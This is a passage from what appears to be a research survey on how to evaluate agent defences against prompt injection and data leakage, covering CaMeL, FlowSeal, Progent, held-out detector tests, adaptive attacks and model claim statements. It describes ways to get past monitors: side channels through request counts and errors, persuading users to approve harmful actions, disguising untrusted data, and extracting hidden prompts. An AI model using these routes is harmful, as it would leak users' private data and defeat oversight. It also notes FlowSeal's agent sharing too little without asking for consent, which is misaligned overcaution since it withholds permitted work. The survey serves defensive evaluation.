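CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system and discussed a third, based on timing, which their implementation mitigates. Narisetty and colleagues summarise these results. One of the working channels relies on an indirect dependency. Suppose an agent's program requests a public web page once for each of the user's unpaid bills. Each request contains only a public address, so it passes the label check, but whoever runs the website can learn the number of bills by counting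 the requests.

The other uses errors. If an attacker can make the program stop with an error whenever some private fact is true, the attacker can learn that fact from the absence of the program's next message, even if that message would have contained nothing private.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the restricted version of Python that CaMeL uses for its programs. Errors can change which steps run, and the types of values may not be known in advance, so it is hard to predict where information might go. The paper concludes that these features prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

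Tracking the conditions behind each step, as CaMeL's strict mode does, would catch more of these leaks. But it makes the monitor more complex, and Narisetty and colleagues note that this conflicts with keeping a monitor small enough to verify. A more complex monitor leaves more room for errors in the part of the system that everything else relies on.

### Models inside fixed rules

Some systems apply a fixed rule whose result depends on a language model's judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FlowSeal, which protects a person's records when an outsider tries to get them from an assistant through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. The outsider might present the request as work on a shared document, or arrange for the assistant to reveal facts through the entries it leaves unchanged.

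Code outside the agent's model intercepts each attempt to send or share information. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to known bad ones. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and labels it SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it directly.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof is simple because every outgoing message must pass the check. But it doesn't establish how often the checker is wrong, which can only be measured. In their conclusion, they describe FlowSeal as "formally guaranteeing that sensitive records cannot reach unauthorized destinations", without mentioning the exception for checker errors.

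Across eight kinds of attack, 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. The highest rate came from 571 scenarios, each run once, of which about 19 leaked. Shim and colleagues identify paraphrase as the checker's main weakness. In another case, a labelling error caused the leak when FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered as protected.

They also replaced the checker with fixed answers and repeated the shared-document attack. The attack results come from 105 scenarios with three runs each:

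| Checker's answer | Attack runs with a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | 1.0% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Always SAFE | 28.1% | 79.4% |

The checker clearly provides much of the protection. However, the version that always answers BLOCKED still leaked in 1.9% of runs (six of 315), although the theorem predicts no leaks. The theorem's exception can't explain these leaks, because the checker never answered SAFE. The language model that judged the runs may have made mistakes, or information may have left through a route that the interceptor didn't check. In that second case, the software didn't match the proof.

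In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes policies, and a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each one with the old policy. Progent adopts the new policy automatically if it allows fewer calls, but somebody must approve it if it allows more. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

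In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes sending a Slack message that summarizes recent emails, so the model proposes permission to read emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts the messages to that name. If a later email contains an injection and the model also proposes permission to send email, the solver flags the change as an expansion.

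The guarantee's usefulness depends on how permission expansions are approved. Progent can send them to a person, deny them all or approve them all. Automatic approval satisfies the theorem but lets an attacker gain any permission that the model proposes. Automatic denial would make the to-do list impossible to complete. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which suggests that a person could review them. However, an attacker would concentrate on those updates.

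Monotonic confinement also starts from the first policy, so if the model initially allows the agent to email anyone, an attacker doesn't need to expand the policy. Approved policies can also be too broad. In the example, the agent may send Slack messages to anyone until the model restricts the recipient to the user's name. This gap is much like the one in Late Fence.

In their overview, Shi and colleagues define an expansion as an update that permits a strictly larger set of calls, and they treat every other update as a narrowing. But an update could remove permission to read files and add permission to send email. By their definition this is a narrowing, even though it permits a call that the old policy forbade. The guarantee holds only if the solver treats such an update as an expansion.

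### The Wi-Fi handshake

A correct proof can also leave out behaviour that turns out to matter. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, begins a connection with a four-message exchange called the four-way handshake. The handshake confirms that the device and the network know the same secret and creates a new key for encrypting their traffic. A 2005 proof showed that this key stays secret, and researchers had separately proved the encryption method secure.

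*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that an attacker could decrypt wireless traffic even though, as Vanhoef notes, nobody had found a weakness in the handshake's design in 14 years. Devices resend handshake messages because wireless messages sometimes get lost. By making a device process one of these messages again, the attacker causes it to reinstall a key it is already using, which resets a counter that should never repeat while the key is in use.

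The counter matters because WPA2 combines the key and the counter to produce a stream of bits, *k*, which it then combines with the message. If the counter repeats, two messages, m₁ and m₂, receive the same stream:

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The symbol ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, so the two copies of *k* cancel out. An attacker who intercepts c₁ and c₂ and guesses m₁ correctly can therefore calculate m₂ without knowing the key.

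The 2005 proof remained correct. As Vanhoef explains, it showed that the negotiated key is secret, and the attack doesn't reveal that key. The encryption proof also remained valid for a counter that never repeats. The failure came from how key negotiation and encryption worked together when a device reinstalled a key, which neither proof covered.

Agents can have the same problem. Dongol's Leaky Summariser is secure if it has only the tool for reading the inbox or only the tool for requesting web pages, but it leaks when it has both. Proving that each part of an agent is secure therefore doesn't prove that the whole agent is secure.

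### The price in completed tasks

Rules that block attacks can also block the user's own work. The published figures vary a good deal with the system, model and tasks:

| System | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, with o3 | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo under attack, with Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| FlowSeal's interceptor | Requests that need no private data, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 72.4% |

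CaMeL's performance penalty was modest with o3 but much larger in the AutoDojo tests with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

FlowSeal's figure excludes tasks in which the agent should share private data. When the owner was willing to consent, the agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. The agent often didn't ask for consent. Some of FlowSeal's low leak rate may therefore come from a general reluctance to share.

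Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because a task counts as failed if the defended agent needs any human approval, while the undefended agent can take every action without it. Many real products ask users to approve important actions anyway. A basic information-flow system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent that always asked, and completed just as many tasks.

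This is a good reason not to attribute the whole 30% to security. However, the researchers counted approvals only for tasks the agent completed, and assumed the user would approve every request. They also ran these tests without attacks, so the results don't show how well people would recognise a harmful request.

An agent whose monitor denies every call is relatively secure only because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send anything either. FlowSeal comes close to this case when its checker always returns BLOCKED.

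## Evidence that would support a claim about unseen attacks

A defence that blocks every attack and one that blocks only the attack categories in a benchmark will both have zero leaks on that benchmark. Telling them apart requires a test on which their results would differ, or evidence about how the defence works.

### Held-out categories

Developers can run one such test with the benchmark they already have. They set aside an attack category before they design, train or tune the defence, then test the finished defence on it. They can repeat this with each category in turn. If C is the full set of categories and *c* is the one set aside, the procedure is:

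train and tune on C without *c*, then measure the leak rate on *c*

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small language model to label prompts as malicious or benign. Akhi left three kinds of attack out of the training: obfuscation, which hides the instruction in an encoding; payload splitting, which divides it into pieces for the model to reassemble; and attacks in languages other than English. The detector was tested on these and on kinds it had seen in training, the latter with new wording in new documents.

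The detector caught all 323 familiar attacks, which gives an upper bound of 0.92% on the miss rate. That bound may well be right for familiar attacks, but the detector missed about 55% of the 488 attacks of the withheld kinds. Of these, it caught 88% of the payload splitting attacks but only 18% of the obfuscated ones.

Akhi then added 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting to the training data. On the remaining attacks of those two kinds, mixed with benign prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the familiar kinds nor a larger model had a comparable effect. But the detector had partly learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack. On a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A held-out test should therefore include harmless text that resembles the withheld attacks. Otherwise, a detector that flags anything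 unusual would seem to generalise well.

Akhi's prompts are synthetic, but detectors also do worse on unfamiliar data from other sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text, about 105,000 samples. The detectors were simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations. Fomin left out one dataset at a time and measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious sample higher than a random benign one.

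For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test samples came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the reason may be that 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their samples correctly by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

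| Detector | What was new in the test | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi's classifier | Three kinds of attack | 100% of attacks caught | 45% |
| Fomin's classifier, Llama 3.1 8B | The dataset | AUC 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Fomin's classifier, Qwen 3.5 2B | The dataset | AUC 0.998 | 0.829 |

Not every detector gets worse on unseen attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which protects the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. AdvGuard screens each query and looks for groups of similar queries within a session, because attackers often rephrase the same request. When the researchers left out one family of attacks at a time, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attack queries on average, with no false alarms.

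This is a good result, plausibly because many extraction methods repeat similar queries. However, AdvGuard's recall was lower in the main test, between 91.1% and 100%, so the held-out test may have been easier in some other way. The attack families also all try to extract hidden instructions through the user's own queries. Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive only through documents or tools, so the result supports a claim about new extraction methods but not about an injection in an email.

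### New secrets, new wording and new kinds of attack

Researchers use words such as "unseen" for several different tests. For example, Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM with new secrets, but not necessarily with new kinds of attack.

Another test is whether a detector catches attacks with new wording. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injections that take effect only when a trigger appears. The researchers built the training and test attacks from separate sets of phrases, and the detector caught 88.0% of the test attacks with a false alarm rate of 4.7%. It had never seen the test phrases, but it had trained on the same kind of attack. In an easier version without surrounding text, the AUC was 0.9999. The researchers warn that a score so close to perfect can't show whether the detector really generalised or learned a shortcut.

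The detector in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* was tested on new disguises for secrets. On attack prompts kept out of its training, it had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.73 for a text search. It reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, so it depends less on how the secret will look. But the researchers did not test secrets that leave through the arguments of tool calls, which they call a severe blind spot, so the detector could miss even an undisguised secret sent that way.

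An attack's category is a poor guide to how new the attack is. When Fomin held out indirect injection datasets one at a time, the detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in one but labelled only 63.1% of another correctly. Holding out all the indirect injection datasets together lowered average accuracy on them only from 62.3% to 61.6%. For harmful requests, the same change lowered it from 71.1% to 44.6%. Some datasets within a category seem to differ from each other almost as much as from the rest of the benchmark.

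Who chooses the held-out category also matters. If developers know about the category while choosing a detector's features, they can design for it without training on any examples of it. Having an outsider write the category after the developers freeze the defence avoids this problem. The category is no longer held out once the developers change the defence in response to the result.

Finally, the number of categories limits what a perfect result can show. Leaving out each of PRISM's 13 categories in turn and recording no leaks would give 13 trials of generalisation to a new category. The upper bound on the share of categories that leak would still be 20.6% at best. That would be much better evidence than the current zero-leak result, but far from enough to show that unseen categories are safe.

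### Adaptive tests and the strength of the attacker

Held-out attacks are still fixed in advance. Fomin notes that a detector could do well on unfamiliar datasets and remain vulnerable to someone who designs attacks to evade it. For rule-based defences, Narisetty and colleagues published a protocol in June 2026 for testing against such attackers. The attacker knows the defence and its policy, and uses four families of attack:

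- optimising text against the deployed monitor
- making untrusted data look trusted, where an attacker can influence its label
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for side channels in the fixed rules

The testers measure how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended agent, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computation the monitor adds. The number of approval requests matters because a defence can shift difficult decisions to a tired user. The protocol lists AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench as test environments, but a corrected AgentDojo is the better choice because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in Agent Security Bench.

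Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template in their own trial against Progent, so most of this protocol remains untried. The protocol calls for a strong, optimised attack but doesn't specify how much effort that requires. This gap is serious because a failed attack is evidence for a defence only to the extent that the attacker would have broken a weaker one.

Let π be the probability that a particular team would break the defence if it were breakable. If the team fails, the odds that the defence is unbreakable by that kind of attack increase by this factor:

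1 / (1 − π)

If a team has a 95% chance of breaking a breakable defence, its failure to break a defence multiplies the odds that the defence is unbreakable by 20. If the team's chance is only 10%, the factor is about 1.1, so its failure is almost no evidence.

Nobody knows π exactly, but testers can estimate it by running the same attacks on an undefended agent and on defences that other people have broken. Nayan and colleagues did something like this with two automated attackers that revise their queries after each response. The attackers recovered the exact hidden instructions from undefended models in 73% to 95% of cases. They succeeded in 22% to 93% of cases against a defence that repeats protective instructions around the user's query, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard.

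Those comparisons show that the attackers were capable, which makes AdvGuard's result much more informative. However, both attacks already existed, so nobody had designed them to avoid the groups of similar queries that AdvGuard detects. An attacker who knew about this feature might vary the queries more or spread them across accounts. (Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who work together across accounts.)

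Nasr and colleagues' attack methods have a stronger record, since they broke all 12 defences they were tested on. That result gives a rough lower bound of 78% for π. If π is at least that high, surviving the same methods would multiply the odds by at least 4.5. But π may be much lower for a monitor with fixed rules, which Nasr and colleagues did not test.

Human testers are worth including because they can abandon one kind of attack and invent another, while an automated search usually improves the kind it started with. This may help explain why people outdid the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' comparison. People are expensive, though, and a second team may not reproduce the first team's results, so a good test would use both methods and save every attempt. At least some of the testers should have had no part in building the defence.

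A report of an adaptive test should state how many people took part, how experienced they were, how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made and what feedback they received after each one. For automated attacks, it should name the attacking model and the number of rounds. Success rates at several points during the test are more useful than a final rate alone. For example, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard rose only slightly after the second round, which suggests that more rounds of the same search would have added little.

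If no attack succeeds, there is no such curve to examine, but the comparison defences still show how long the attackers normally need. A team that usually takes 50 attempts to break a defence learns little if it stops after ten. Even a long, well-documented failure to break a defence is evidence only about the attackers and software versions in the test.

### Checking why an attack failed

An attack may fail because the defence removed the secret, or because the model happened not to reveal it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a small benchmark that separates these explanations. It tests whether planted text can change an agent's task, expose another customer's secret or make the agent choose a forbidden tool.

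Alpay and Alpay paired each attack with a control run that had the same request and permitted content but no planted instruction or secret. They subtracted the violation rate in the control runs from the rate under attack to exclude violations that would have happened anyway. The control runs had no violations, so the subtraction changed nothing.

They also checked whether the text that each defence passed to the model still contained the forbidden string. The table gives results for two of the three tests, with 16 attack runs for each defence (eight tasks on each of two small models).

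| Defence | Task changed | Planted string removed | Secret exposed | Secret removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 | 0% | 3 of 16 | 0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 1 of 16 | 0% | 9 of 16 | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 of 16 | 62.5% | 2 of 16 | 0% |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0 of 16 | 100% |
| Combined defences | 0 of 16 | 100% | 0 of 16 | 100% |

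In the first test, the undefended agent scored zero although the model received every attack. With the combined defences, it also scored zero, but the defences had removed the planted string, a difference that only the inspection shows.

The inspection also adds a good deal to the zeros for exposed secrets. No exposures in 16 independent runs gives an upper bound of 17%, which is weak evidence by itself. But if the secret never reached the model, the model could expose it only by guessing it. Alpay and Alpay express this by dividing the overall risk R into two parts:

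R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

Here q is the share of cases in which the forbidden string still reaches the model, p_open is the chance of a violation in those cases, and p_closed is the chance in the others. If q is zero, the overall chance of a violation is p_closed. A single guess at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and for a long random password the chance is negligible. These figures don't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

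The check searches only for the exact string, so it would miss an encoded or reworded copy of the secret. It also relies on correct labels, since a record filed under the wrong customer might stay in the text. The check therefore supports a claim about removing a particular piece of information in particular tasks. Extending that claim to new tasks requires evidence that the removal works there too.

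Keeping a secret out of a model's context has an advantage over filtering the model's output. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) shows that a secret in the context slightly changes the probabilities of the model's words, even when it answers an unrelated question. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which secret best explains the answers. The researchers identified 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly, using about 20 answers from Qwen3-8B after strict removal of near copies of the secret. An output filter could pass all of these answers, but the method would have nothing to detect if the PIN had never reached the model.

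### Testing the assumptions of a proof

A proof covers every attack in its threat model, so testing more of those attacks adds little evidence. Tests are more useful for checking whether the software satisfies the proof's assumptions, such as that every tool call passes through the monitor.

To test that requirement, a tester can record all outgoing network traffic and compare it with the monitor's log. Every request that left the machine should appear in the log as allowed. A single exception shows that the requirement is not met, even if the request was harmless and no attack was under way. Lan and colleagues similarly used observed network traffic as evidence of what had leaked, because the agent's text did not reveal it.

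If the proof covers any call the model could make, the tester can replace the model with a simple program that attempts every forbidden call directly. The tester then doesn't have to persuade a language model to misbehave. This avoids the problem in Narisetty and colleagues' Workspace test, where the undefended agent ignored the attacks, so the monitor had nothing to block.

Similar tests can check other assumptions:

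| Assumption | Possible test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor approves outside content before the model reads it | Put a unique string in each document and record the model's input | A string appears before the monitor's approval |
| An attacker can't detect refused calls | Compare what an outsider receives with and without a refused call | Any difference the threat model lets the attacker see |
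| A new session keeps nothing from untrusted content | Plant a string in one session and search the next session's input | The string appears again |
| Outsiders can't write to trusted sources | Try to change each source from an outside account | Any successful change |

The tests have to run on the finished product, and again after each update, which might add a browser or a memory feature.

Passing tests of the assumptions doesn't prove them. A recorder on the network would miss data written to a shared disk, for example, and a search for a string would miss a summary of the same content. Sometimes developers can enforce an assumption instead of testing it. A firewall that accepts connections only from the monitor would stop the agent's other programs from reaching the network, including programs nobody thought to test. The guarantee then depends on the firewall working, but the firewall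 is probably easier to inspect than every program the agent can run.

### Are benchmark zeros the best evidence available?

Someone might object that it is always possible to demand more evidence. A held-out category is only one category, adaptive attackers eventually stop, and assumption tests cover only some conditions. If no test can establish universal safety, perhaps people should accept a zero-leak result on a large benchmark as the best evidence they can get.

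Fixed benchmarks take few resources to run, other researchers can repeat them, and every defence faces the same attacks. Alpay and Alpay point out that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another, which can easily happen in adaptive tests. Held-out tests also require a new round of training for each category. Fomin's simple classifiers trained in minutes, but repeated training could be impractical for larger detectors.

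No test establishes universal safety, but some tests are more informative than others. Akhi's detector caught every familiar attack but missed more than half of the unfamiliar ones, and those misses showed up only in the held-out test. For some defences, developers can also offer a proof.

Developers can instead make a claim that matches their evidence. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, limits its threat model to six types of attack from an attacker who receives no feedback and does not adapt. Nayan and colleagues write that reducing measured leakage "does not establish formal confidentiality". According to Alpay and Alpay, a low violation rate supports a claim about the model's behaviour if the model can read the forbidden string, but a claim about what reached the model if a defence has removed the string.

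Such claims are more useful than a zero-leak result alone because a buyer can compare them with the intended use. A company whose agent reads only internal documents might accept a detector that hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks, but a company whose agent reads strangers' emails probably should not.

### Two model statements

For a trained detector with no leaks in 2,000 tasks, using PRISM's published details, a suitable statement would be:

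With the detector running, no final output contained a stored secret in plain text across 2,000 synthetic tasks covering 13 attack categories; without it, 1,424 of the tasks leaked. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate for tasks from the same source is 0.15%. The bound is higher if related tasks tend to leak together. The count does not cover encoded or paraphrased secrets, tool calls, logs or messages between agents. The developers trained the detector on a different simulated company with different secrets, but they report no tests on held-out attack categories or against adaptive attackers, so the result does not show protection against other kinds of attack.

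If the developers later ran a held-out test, they could add the leak rate for each withheld category and narrow the warning about other attacks.

For a proved fence like Dongol's, the statement should keep the theorem separate from the tests of the software. The letters stand for figures that the developers would supply:

A computer-checked theorem states that injected calls reveal nothing to an attacker beyond what the agent's planned task could reveal. It covers any text an attacker might write, provided that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent first reads untrusted content, and that the monitor has by then permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The theorem also assumes that outside content enters only through reads the monitor controls, that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, that the attacker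 can't see timing or refused calls, and that the run ends. In N runs of software version V, every outgoing network request matched a call the monitor had allowed. The developers tested the assumptions about reads and refused calls and found no violations, though the tests can't rule them out. The theorem does not cover injected programs that change the agent's memory, misleading answers, or harmful actions that disclose nothing. The agent completed A of B ordinary tasks with this defense and C without it.
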